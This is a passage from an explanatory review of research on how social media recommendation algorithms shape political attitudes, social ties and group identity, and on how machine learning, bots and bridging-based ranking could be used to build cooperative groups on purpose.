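| Liu and colleagues | 8,883, about 23 minutes | More slanted or more extreme videos | Little or no change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, one week | Hostile posts moved down or up | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
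| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | About 3,800, seven weeks | Ranking switched off | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | About 1,200, seven weeks | Ranking switched on | Some opinions more conservative, party unchanged |

None of the experiments that only switched off a ranking system found an effect. The experiments that did find one either introduced ranking to people who had been avoiding it or targeted the posts most likely to cause ill feeling. Sample size doesn't explain this pattern, because the largest experiment found no change in attitudes and the two clearest effects come from fairly small samples.

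The studies also measured different outcomes. People may change their view of a current news story more easily than their view of gun control, which they have probably argued about for years. All these results could therefore be correct. They also don't rule out a large effect that none of the designs could detect, such as one that builds up over ten years.

### What X promotes in 2026

X has rewritten its feed since these experiments, so their findings about its content may be out of date. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports an audit of X that used AI agents in place of human volunteers. The For You feed contained 39 per cent more toxic posts, 32 per cent more polarising posts and 14 per cent more political posts than the Following feed. It also contained more right-leaning posts, but not more left-leaning ones.

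The algorithm showed the extra right-leaning posts to left-leaning and right-leaning users alike. This shifts all their feeds in the same direction and leaves the gap between the two sides' feeds about the same, whereas giving each side more of its own content would widen it. People can still move apart if they respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest this, since Republicans and independents changed their opinions and Democrats mostly did not. In 2023, the algorithm also seems to have tailored one kind of content to each side, because it promoted activists from a user's own camp more strongly than those from the other.

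*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in their feeds in the autumn of 2024. Participants rated 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and a language model judged which values each post expressed. The researchers calculated correlations between the two, which run from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings).

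Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow those who cared about similar things. But users' values correlated at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from among these posts (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans).

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies were only 7 per cent of recorded responses, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about immigration may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those, and see still more.

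The study observed people without changing their feeds, so it can't establish that this loop exists. It also has limited data on responses, with only 961 from 149 people. In an interview reported by Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein declined to speculate much about why the parties differ. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with what they dislike.

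Either way, the finding does not fit well with the idea that a ranked feed surrounds people with those who agree with them. The accounts a person follows seem to fit that description better than the feed does. A feed full of infuriating opponents could still strengthen a political camp by making party membership more salient, in Turner's terms. However, the 2023 null result on party feeling is evidence against a large effect of this kind within seven weeks.

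Bots are useful here because they have no opinions to change. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, a 2021 experiment, researchers released politically neutral bots on Twitter and varied the first account each one followed. Bots that started with a right-leaning source stayed on the conservative side, both in what they saw and in what they posted. Those that started with a left-leaning source drifted towards the centre. The first few connections can therefore affect where an account ends up even if its owner has no political preference, though people can leave a part of the network they dislike.

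### How ranking changes what people post

All the experiments above changed what some people saw, while everyone else went on posting as before. Kalra notes that TipTop's video creators had no reason to change their videos, because only 1 per cent of users received the random feed. This made her experiment easier to interpret, but it also meant the experiment couldn't measure how ranking could affect politics by changing what creators make.

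Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages over others, that people learn which kinds of posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is posted for everyone to see. For example, a local politician might post ten times a week, with two of those posts attacking the other party. If the attacks get 500 likes each and her news about road repairs gets 50, she might post six attacks a week a year later. Her followers would then see more attacks in both the chronological and algorithmic feeds. An experiment comparing the two feeds would not detect this change, because it affects both.

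The mix of political posts could change even if no politician changed what they write about. Politicians who enjoy attacking opponents might gain followers and post more, while those who write about road repairs might lose interest and leave.

There is good evidence that such rewards exist. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which attacks on the other party drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about the other political side drew especially many comments and angry reactions. Facebook had already announced that it would give more weight to comments and reactions to bring people closer together, and this change may have helped such posts spread.

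*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter users slightly preferred the posts the ranking algorithm chose for them overall, but were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose. Those political posts tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. A politician who follows engagement figures would therefore learn what people react to, which can differ from what they would choose.

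In Piccardi and colleagues' data, however, participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Whether hostility increases engagement may depend on who is posting. An attack by a member of Congress could get a lot of engagement because it reaches loyal supporters, and legislative news could get little because it is dull.

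Showing that attacks are rewarded also does not prove that people respond by attacking more. A politician might ignore the engagement figures, or might have become more aggressive because of a close election. To test whether people respond to the rewards, a platform could hide the like counts from a random selection of politicians, or stop ranking their posts by predicted response, and see whether their posts changed over the following year. To measure the effect on the whole supply of posts, it would have to change the ranking for everyone in some countries or regions and leave it alone in others, because an experiment on scattered individuals cannot measure that effect, however many take part.

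### Followers and members

The X experiment traces the effects of ranking as far as ties, one of the five steps described at the beginning. Switching the algorithm on caused people to follow more conservative activists, an effect the researchers could identify because they assigned the switch at random. Among the feed experiments described here, this one provides the clearest evidence that ranking can change who is connected to whom.

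But the ties ran in only one direction. An activist with half a million followers doesn't know each of them, and a new follower may not know any of the others. Gauthier and colleagues recorded which accounts people followed, but did not report whether the new followers replied to, followed or met each other, so the finding is only about the audience of an existing political camp. An audience can become a group if its members start talking in the replies and recognise each other's names, but showing that this happened would need separate evidence.

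Data on people's opinions can't replace evidence about whom they follow and interact with, because two people can come to agree about Ukraine without ever hearing of each other. Someone can also join a circle of people who reply to one activist every evening, make friends there, and keep all their old opinions. The surveys on policy would not detect that change.

The questions about party would not detect him either. They could show whether the algorithm had strengthened or weakened people's attachment to two groups that existed long before X. If he now thinks of the people who regularly reply to the activist as "us", he belongs to a group that may have no name outside the app, and he can still truthfully tell YouGov that he is an independent.

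## How can researchers tell whether an algorithm made a group?

Suppose thirty people on X reply to the same activist every evening and have come to think of each other as "us". A researcher who wants to know whether X's algorithm made this group faces two problems. First, the thirty were probably alike before they met, and similar people tend to find each other even without an algorithm. Second, most of what she could study, such as the posts they read and the accounts they followed, dates from a time when the algorithm was already choosing what to show them.

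### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

*Algorithmic confounding* occurs when someone models users' behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. On the small video site, for example, Ana's and Ben's histories became identical only because the program had recommended each one's video to the other.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user picked one item, based on a rough idea of how much they would enjoy it and how high the recommender had ranked it. The study measured how similar two users had become with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one of them has consumed. For Ana and Ben, the index rises from 0.5, when they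 share two of four items, to 1, when they have consumed all the same items.

People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one based on exactly what each user would enjoy. When a recommender trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. When it retrained at every step, they became more and more alike without enjoying their choices more. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those who had become most like the user with the closest tastes to their own.

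Researchers can't make this comparison outside a simulation, because nobody knows people's true tastes. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to at least record their recommendations alongside what people did. Researchers could then see which of Ana's videos the program had suggested.

A field experiment suggests that a recommender can learn from behaviour that somebody else has prompted. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and their use of the app stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped. Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed that some users liked celebrity videos more than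 the recommender had estimated, and that it then kept recommending them. A researcher who ran a clustering program a month later might have found a new group of celebrity fans. These users may have liked such videos all along, but the system detected their taste because of the campaign.

### Five hundred simulated users

To find out how much people would cluster without a recommender, a researcher would ideally compare two platforms that are identical except that only one has a recommender. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform for this kind of comparison. A language model played each of its 500 users, following a description based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. The users could post about news stories, repost and follow each other. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they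 followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

The simulated users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the *E-I index*, which is (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of ties between the parties and I the number within them. It runs from −1, when nobody follows the other side, to 1, when everybody follows only the other side. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 8 per cent of ties crossed party lines.

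Larooij and Törnberg conclude that partisan clusters can form without recommendation algorithms. Their basic feed promoted popular posts, so it did involve some ranking. The better support for their conclusion is that clustering did not fall when they replaced the popular posts with the newest ones. So partisan clusters on a real platform are not in themselves evidence that its ranking made them. A researcher has to show more clustering with the ranking than without it.

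They tested six changes, in more extreme versions than a company would be likely to adopt:

| Change | Ties between parties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts | No increase | Followers much more evenly spread, but extreme users gained influence |
| Show strangers' less popular posts | No measurable change | Followers somewhat more evenly spread |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little change | Little change |
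| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | From about 8 to 13 per cent | Extreme users lost their advantage, but fewer posts got most of the attention |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | More following and reposting |
| Hide profiles | Little change | Little change |

Favouring empathy and reasoning, often called "bridging", helped most, but 87 per cent of ties still stayed within a party.

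These figures depend heavily on how the researchers described the users to the language model. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), co-written by one of the original researchers, tested the same platform again. The original descriptions included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and organisations that the user loved or hated. With these descriptions, almost no ties formed between the parties, even when the feed favoured posts from the other side. When the researchers deleted the lists, party labels and past votes but kept each user's ideology and main political concerns, the share of cross-party ties approached the 21.5 per cent that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter.

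Michailidis and his co-authors also told half the users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. As the political statements disappeared, the users divided increasingly over soccer, though never as sharply as they had over politics. Real people who dislike soccer rarely choose their friends for that reason. The simulated users seem to have treated every sentence in their description as an instruction, so the original −0.84 is weak evidence of how strongly real Americans would cluster without ranking.

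Even the layout of a description can change how language models behave in a simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Rewriting the same description as a bullet list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and changed it by about one point in another. Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary such details before drawing conclusions, with stricter checks for claims about policy than for early exploration.

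Simulated users sometimes react in the same direction as people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts. Adding news made them engage with more news, as it had in an experiment with humans. Putting two news posts at or near the top had a far larger effect, raising news from 1 to 41 per cent of everything they did. But the human experiment tested only adding news, so it doesn't show whether people would react as strongly to its position. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

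### Predictions that come true because of the prediction

Whether the users are real or simulated, a platform's model influences the behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy and so undermines the forecast. In the 1950s other economists replied that at least one forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

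An invented example shows how a recommender can arrive at such a forecast. Every month, an app predicts what share of its new radio fans will join a radio club, and the higher the prediction, the more it promotes the club. If it predicted zero, 20 per cent would join. Each percentage point added to the prediction raises the share who join by half a point. The app starts by predicting 20 per cent, and 30 per cent join. It retrains and predicts 30 per cent, and 35 per cent join. With further retraining, both the prediction and the share who join approach 40 per cent, where they are equal.

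Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* when the data it helps to produce give no reason to change it, and they compare this to an echo chamber. In the example, the final prediction is perfect, even though half the members joined because of the app. A platform can improve its predictions by learning what people are like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and researchers can't tell which happened from accuracy alone.

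### How far a platform can move people

*Performative power* measures how much a platform can change its users by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

- U is the set of people in question, |U| is how many there are, and u is one of them.
- F is the set of actions the platform could take, such as different ranking rules, and f is one of these actions.
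- z(u) is what a researcher records about person u as things stand, and z_f(u) is what she would record if the platform took action f.
- dist is the distance between the two records. For a single number, such as hours of viewing, it is the size of the difference.
- E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for everyone in U.
- sup picks the largest value that any of the actions would give or approach.

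Performative power is the average change per person under the platform's most influential action. Testing any one action gives a lower bound on performative power, because no action has a larger average effect than the most influential one.

The definition says nothing about groups, but z(u) can be anything a researcher is able to record. Take the 10,000 radio fans who see the same feed without knowing of each other. With invented numbers, two changes to their app might have these effects:

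| Average per fan (invented) | Now | Comments added | Fans suggested to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fans they message every week | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Identification with other fans, from 1 to 7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If these are the only possible actions and nobody's figures fall, the app's power over ties is 1.6 and its power over identification is 1.5. Suggestions produce the maximum for ties, and comments produce the maximum for identification. So a platform can have a lot of power over whom people talk to through a feature that does little for their sense of belonging.

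An experiment that compares averages can underestimate performative power, because opposite changes cancel out in an average, while the formula counts the size of each person's change. If comments made half of the fans feel one point closer to the others and half feel one point more distant, the average would stay at 1.5, but the formula would give 1.

The formula also doesn't measure how ties fit together. If every fan gains two ties, the formula gives 2 whether the fans form 2,500 separate rings of four or one ring of 10,000. To measure how ties fit together, a researcher could let u stand for a town instead of a person, and let z(u) be the number of sets of five or more fans there who all know each other.

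*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports the best-known field measurement. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their web search results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result received 42 per cent fewer clicks. When it moved the result down two places, clicks fell by more than half. People's interests were the same in every arrangement, so these clicks depended on position.

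Hardt and colleagues point out that researchers can reuse effects from other studies as lower bounds on a platform's power. For example, the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off gives a lower bound on X's power over whom people follow. Switching the algorithm on and switching it off did not have equal and opposite effects, so the bound depends on which feed people start with.

### A measure for each step

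For each of the five steps from category to lasting group, researchers need a separate measure and a comparison that accounts for how alike people would have been without the algorithm.

| Step | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A category exists | Audit of the platform's labels and clusters | How people describe themselves |
| Similar treatment | Overlap in what people are shown | Equally similar people with a feed that ignores their behaviour |
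| Ties | Change in follows, replies and messages | Randomised control group |
| Identification | Questions about belonging | Randomised control group |
| Persistence | Contact after the system stops | People for whom it continues |

Platforms keep changing their systems, so researchers need to record when they audited a platform's categories. Ionescu and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which version of a system a study evaluated.

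Researchers can measure how similarly an algorithm treats two people by applying the Jaccard index to the posts they were shown instead of those they watched. If two people each see 100 posts and 40 are the same, they have seen 160 different posts between them, and the index is 0.25. If pairs with equally similar interests score 0.10 when they get posts at random, the system is responsible for much of the overlap. Similar feeds may also affect how people write. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026), which examines the language of Bluesky users, argues that repeated exposure to particular topics and styles in feeds may gradually influence people's own. Shared slang would be a useful early sign of a group, but people can also pick it up without caring about anyone else who uses it.

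Researchers can easily misread changes in ties without a control group. In a hypothetical experiment, a platform randomly splits 2,000 moss lovers into two equal groups and suggests that members of the first follow each other. Over six months, the number of ties within the first group rises from 100 to 180, and within the second from 100 to 150. The suggestions then account for 30 of the 80 new ties in the first group. A researcher who saw only that group would probably attribute all 80 to the suggestions.

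Identification is harder to measure, because most scales need a name for the group. Michailidis and colleagues asked their simulated users to rate each party from 0 to 100 and to say which party's members were honest or selfish. Researchers can't ask such questions about a cluster that nobody has named. Worse, asking people how close they feel to "other moss lovers" tells them that the group exists and that they are in it, which is nearly all that Tajfel told his schoolboys. A careful researcher would first ask everyone which groups they belong to, and then ask only a random half about moss lovers. If that half later forms more ties than the other half, the survey has helped to make the group.

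Testing for persistence requires turning the system off for some people and not for others. Removing one feature isn't enough. In the sleep campaign, the effect persisted partly in the software after the clips disappeared, because the recommender had learned from people's reactions to them. To find out whether the effect persists in people, a platform would also have to remove what the system had learned, or look at contact the system doesn't arrange, such as messages and meetings.

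### When one person's treatment reaches another

Platforms usually test new features with an *A/B test*, in which they give the feature to randomly chosen individuals and compare them with everyone else. This works only if one person's result doesn't depend on who else has the feature. Social ties violate that condition because every tie involves a second person. Statisticians call this problem *interference*.

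In the first ring of friends, Dora isn't yet friends with Fay, and Eli isn't yet friends with Gus. Suppose a coin toss assigns Dora and Eli to receive friend suggestions, and Fay and Gus to the control group. Dora adds Fay, and Eli adds Gus. Each of the four has gained one friend, so the average gain is the same in both groups and the test shows no effect, although the suggestions caused both friendships.

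The usual remedy is to randomise whole clusters. If everyone in Dora's ring gets suggestions and nobody in Hana's ring does, the four people in Dora's ring gain one friend each while those in Hana's ring gain none, and the comparison gives the right answer. A real experiment would need many rings, because two could easily differ by chance.

Assigning a feature to whole clusters of people matters even more when researchers study groups than when they study single ties. If a separate coin toss decides whether each person gets the feature, the chance that all ten members of a potential group get it is 1 in 1,024. An ordinary A/B test could therefore find that a feature creates hardly any groups because the feature almost never reaches enough of the people who might form one.

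Randomising clusters has its own drawbacks. If the members of each cluster react alike, an experiment with 10,000 users in 200 clusters can be nearly as imprecise as one with 200 people. Some influence also spreads between clusters, for instance when Dora tells Hana about Fay. Researchers also have to choose the cluster boundaries. A community detection program may use ties that earlier suggestions created, and several divisions may fit equally well. Using towns or schools as clusters avoids that difficulty. But the thirty people who reply to the activist may live in thirty towns, and an experiment by town would have given the algorithm to only some of them. For such groups, a platform could randomise subjects instead, introducing people who share an interest in radios or bread but not people who share an interest in moss or kites.

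Users can also affect each other without any tie between them, because the same model learns from all of them. *Algorithmically Mediated User Relations*, by Kyriakou, Inel and colleagues, provides evidence against the common assumption that a recommender's users are independent. If Ana is in the treatment group and Ben is in the control group, what Ana watches can still change what Ben sees. Randomising clusters of friends does not prevent this, so the platform would have to train a separate model on each group's data.

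### Who can run these studies

Most of these experiments require control over the platform. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) finds few controlled studies of real social media users for this reason. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies constantly run large experiments but rarely disclose them, and work with only a few selected academics. Researchers can use a browser extension to run experiments on individual users without controlling the platform, but to study a cluster this way, they would need every member to install it.

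Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation services and test them on live users. A researcher could offer one feed to whole circles of friends and a different feed to others. The results might not apply to TikTok, since people who join Bluesky and try an experimental feed are probably unusual.

In the European Union, researchers can also request data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It covers platforms and search engines used every month by at least a tenth of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that there were about 25 of these in September 2026. The newest are Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which the European Commission added in August (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

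The article provides two kinds of access. Researchers can ask the platform directly for public data, such as visible posts. For other data, a national regulator must approve them as *vetted researchers*. They apply through an online portal, and the regulator assesses the application and passes requests on to the platform. According to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, applicants must disclose their funding and promise to publish their results. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that applicants can be based outside the EU if they study risks within it.

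The process has started slowly. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, according to their paper *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They sent the application to the Dutch regulator. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, told them it had rejected the application, although two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the scheme. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms in May to help launch the first requests.

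Even researchers whose applications succeed only get data; they can't change anyone's feed. For studying groups, the most useful data might be the records of an experiment the platform has already run, including who received which suggestions and who was still in contact a year later. But vetted researchers can get only the data they need to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, minors or fundamental rights, and what platforms do about them. A study of how Facebook's suggestions affect extremist groups would easily qualify. A study of the no sabo kids might reveal just as much about how groups form, but it probably wouldn't qualify.

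## Can machine learning be used to build groups on purpose?

The recommenders described so far affect groups as a by-product of predicting what people will watch or click. Engineers can also train a program to change a group directly. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) built a "social planner" at Google DeepMind. It recommends whom strangers in an online game should connect with or drop.

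### A game that rewards selfishness

Sixteen people play a game for real money over 15 rounds, without knowing when it will end. Each player is linked to some of the others, called neighbours. In every round, a player either cooperates, paying 0.05 units per neighbour to give each of them 0.10, or defects, paying and giving nothing. The choice applies to all neighbours at once.

Suppose Dora, Eli, Fay and Gus play on their ring of friendships. If all four cooperate, each pays 0.10 and receives 0.20, a net gain of 0.10 a round. If Fay alone defects, she gains 0.20, while Eli and Gus break even. Each player always earns more in a given round by defecting, but if all four defect, they earn nothing.

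After each round, the planner receives the whole network and everyone's latest choice as input and recommends links to make or break. The players decide whether to accept each recommendation.

The planner is a neural network that began with random recommendations and improved by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. This takes far more practice than people could provide, so McKee and colleagues wrote simulated players and fitted them to data from human games. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its disposition, how many neighbours it had and how many of them had just cooperated. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether this meant making or breaking a link, and on the other player's last action. Over up to 50 million simulated rounds, training shifted the planner towards recommendations that produced a higher *reward*, a score combining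 the players' money with the quality of the recommendations.

The researchers then tested the planner on people and compared it with three alternatives:

| Recommendations | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the network never changed | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
| Social planner | 208 | 77.7% |

Across all four conditions, an average of 69.5 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation rose only in the planner's 13 groups, to about eight percentage points above that average. Most of the planner's lead over the unchanging networks came from preventing the usual decline in cooperation.

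### Keeping defectors near cooperators

Earlier researchers had mostly tried to protect cooperators by separating them from defectors, which also punishes defectors by cutting them off from other people's generosity. The planner learned a different strategy. It recommended making almost every missing link between two cooperators and breaking almost every link between two defectors. For mixed pairs, it recommended making 58 per cent of the missing links and breaking half of the existing ones. Defectors received more recommendations to connect with cooperators early on, with an average of 1.4 per defector per round in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

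The resulting networks had a dense centre and a sparse edge. Cooperators made up 97 per cent of the centre. Most defectors ended up at the edge, where they had few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators under the planner, so the strategy did not work by making selfishness unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that it worked partly through a sense of fairness and a wish to conform. Someone whose three neighbours are all generous may feel embarrassed to be the exception, although the choices in the game can't confirm this.

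The researchers also turned the planner's behaviour into a simple rule. The rule recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round, rising to 72.2 per cent by the last. In a test with another 224 people, the rule worked about as well as the neural network, so once machine learning had helped find the strategy, it wasn't needed to carry it out.

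The planner's groups had many more links than the others, but the extra links alone don't seem to explain its success. Cooperation fell when the researchers tried a program that created about as many links but ignored what players had done.

### When kindness to defectors failed

An earlier experiment appears to contradict these results. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had groups of 16 people play a very similar game for 30 rounds. Instead of using a planner with a view of the whole network, they added 16 bots, each linked to one person. The bots always cooperated, and some of them also gave their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link:

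| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The study involved 1,024 people in 64 networks, but each row of the table covers only 128 people in eight networks. The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, which the paper's summary highlights, is also partly due to luck, because those groups happened to start lowest. Comparing their final figure with the 68.1 per cent for random offers gives a more cautious estimate of the effect of dropping defectors.

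Bots that offered defectors new links to cooperators were meant to win the defectors over, as the DeepMind planner did, but cooperation collapsed, probably because these bots only added links. Defectors had more and more cooperators to benefit from, and cooperators had to pay for more and more neighbours. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate when they had many neighbours, and more likely when many of those neighbours cooperated. The DeepMind planner gave defectors only a few cooperative neighbours, and it increasingly cut links to defectors as the game went on.

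Separating defectors also produced different results in the two experiments. Cooperation ended at 79.4 per cent in one and at 61.2 per cent in the other, where McKee and colleagues tested their own version of the idea. An engineer who read only one of the papers could easily choose a policy that failed in the other.

### How many bots would it take?

In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) used mathematics and simulations, with no human players, to study how many bots a network needs. In their model, ordinary players copy neighbours who are doing well. Bots occupy random places in the network and influence their neighbours' earnings, but can't change who is linked to whom.

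One kind of bot rewards cooperators and gives defectors nothing. For cooperation to become more common than defection in the long run, the share of such bots in the network must exceed

p = [(c/b)k − 1] / (k − 1)

Here c is the cost of cooperating with one neighbour, b is the benefit to that neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours each player has. In the DeepMind game, c/b is 0.05/0.10, or one half. If everyone had four neighbours, p would be (2 − 1)/3, so bots would have to make up more than a third of the network.

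Adding bots helps only up to a point. In the paper's main example, where cooperators give up less, bots help most when their share is between 40 and 50 per cent. Above that, they separate cooperators from each other and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

Few people would want to use a social network in which a third of the accounts were bots, but Shirado and Christakis found that a single bot in a group of 16 people could increase cooperation by offering changes to links. Bots that only set a good example made little difference. Changing who is connected to whom therefore seems to require far fewer bots than influencing people through example or reward, although only Shirado and Christakis studied human behaviour.

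### Nudging people towards different teammates

Choosing teammates for a real task is closer to what people do on a platform such as LinkedIn. In *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms*, Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues (2026) studied 332 people who formed 83 teams of four and designed a campaign to recruit volunteer drivers for cancer patients. Some people searched a list of candidates ranked by how well they matched the searcher's wishes. For others, the ranking also favored candidates who would make the team more varied in age, gender, race and skills.

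The altered ranking led participants to invite 10.8 per cent of the suggested people of another race, compared with 6.9 per cent under the ordinary ranking. For people of another gender, the figure rose from 5.8 to 9.8 per cent. Participants learned about the reordering only after the experiment.

Judges also rated the nudged teams' campaigns as more creative than those of teams that had chosen freely, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. Diversity may not explain the difference, because the nudged teams were not measurably more varied than the freely chosen ones, and they did not clearly outperform teams formed at random. People whom the program assigned to highly varied teams without giving them a choice reported communicating with fewer teammates than people in random teams did.

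### Rewarding approval across a divide

On most platforms, users aren't simply cooperators or defectors, so designers have to optimise something else. *Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that get positive reactions from people who normally disagree. Nieman Lab explains that this gives people a reason to think about how their posts will come across to the other side.

Polis, a discussion platform used in Taiwan to find compromises on contested laws, scores each statement by multiplying its levels of support in different opinion groups. If two groups are equally large, a statement supported by 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a statement supported by half of each scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A simple vote would rank them equally, since each has 50 per cent support overall. Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to posts, has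 a similar aim. It estimates how helpful people find a note after removing the effect of their politics.

According to internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, Facebook tested this approach on comments. Nieman Lab reports that comments with positive reactions from diverse audiences were of higher quality and much less likely to be reported for bullying, hate or incitement to violence. These results don't show whether the people who read the comments came to like each other more.

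In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and asked participants how they felt about the political parties. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election, and compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. On average, the new rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 points out of 100, and lowered a broader index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations.

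Only two of the five rankings individually had a statistically significant effect on that index. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning while demoting insults and outrage. The other added news from a balanced set of reliable sources. The ranking closest to Polis, which promoted political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, did not have a clear effect. That ranking relied on predicted approval, so the experiment did not test the effect of promoting posts that both sides had actually approved of.

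With the new rankings, people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who saw the added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on computers, not phones. They expect that a platform could achieve more by changing its ranking for everyone, because the people who write posts would also adapt.

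People in the experiment felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, so the rankings may have slightly weakened two existing political identities. Showing that the rankings also built a group that includes members of both parties would require evidence that Republicans and Democrats formed ties or came to see each other as "us".

### Telling people which communities agree

Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) want platforms to help such groups form by making agreement visible. Their proposal, *Prosocial Media* (also known as *Community by Design*), suggests labelling every post with the communities it unites or divides. A Republican might learn that a post is popular among Republicans but divides Americans as a whole.

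The labels are meant to create *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The 10,000 radio fans who all see the same feed lack this knowledge. If the app labelled a video "radio repairers agree on this", each of them would learn that the others existed, which could help turn a cluster into a group. But an inaccurate label could also become true if people adopted an opinion because they believed their community already held it.

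Under the proposal, an algorithm first looks for communities, using data such as ties, memberships and reactions to posts. Each community stays in a public register until someone whom the platform accepts as its representative claims it, which makes it active. To play much of a role, it also needs enough members who agree to join. The platform would almost be advertising for what Bourdieu calls a spokesperson, who turns a class on paper into a group.

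Each post gets a score for each community. The score is the interest the post attracts multiplied by the larger of two numbers, one for how well the post unites the community and one for how clearly it represents a side in one of the community's debates. The platform then weights each score by how attached the user is to that community and by a number that the community can raise, generally by paying more.

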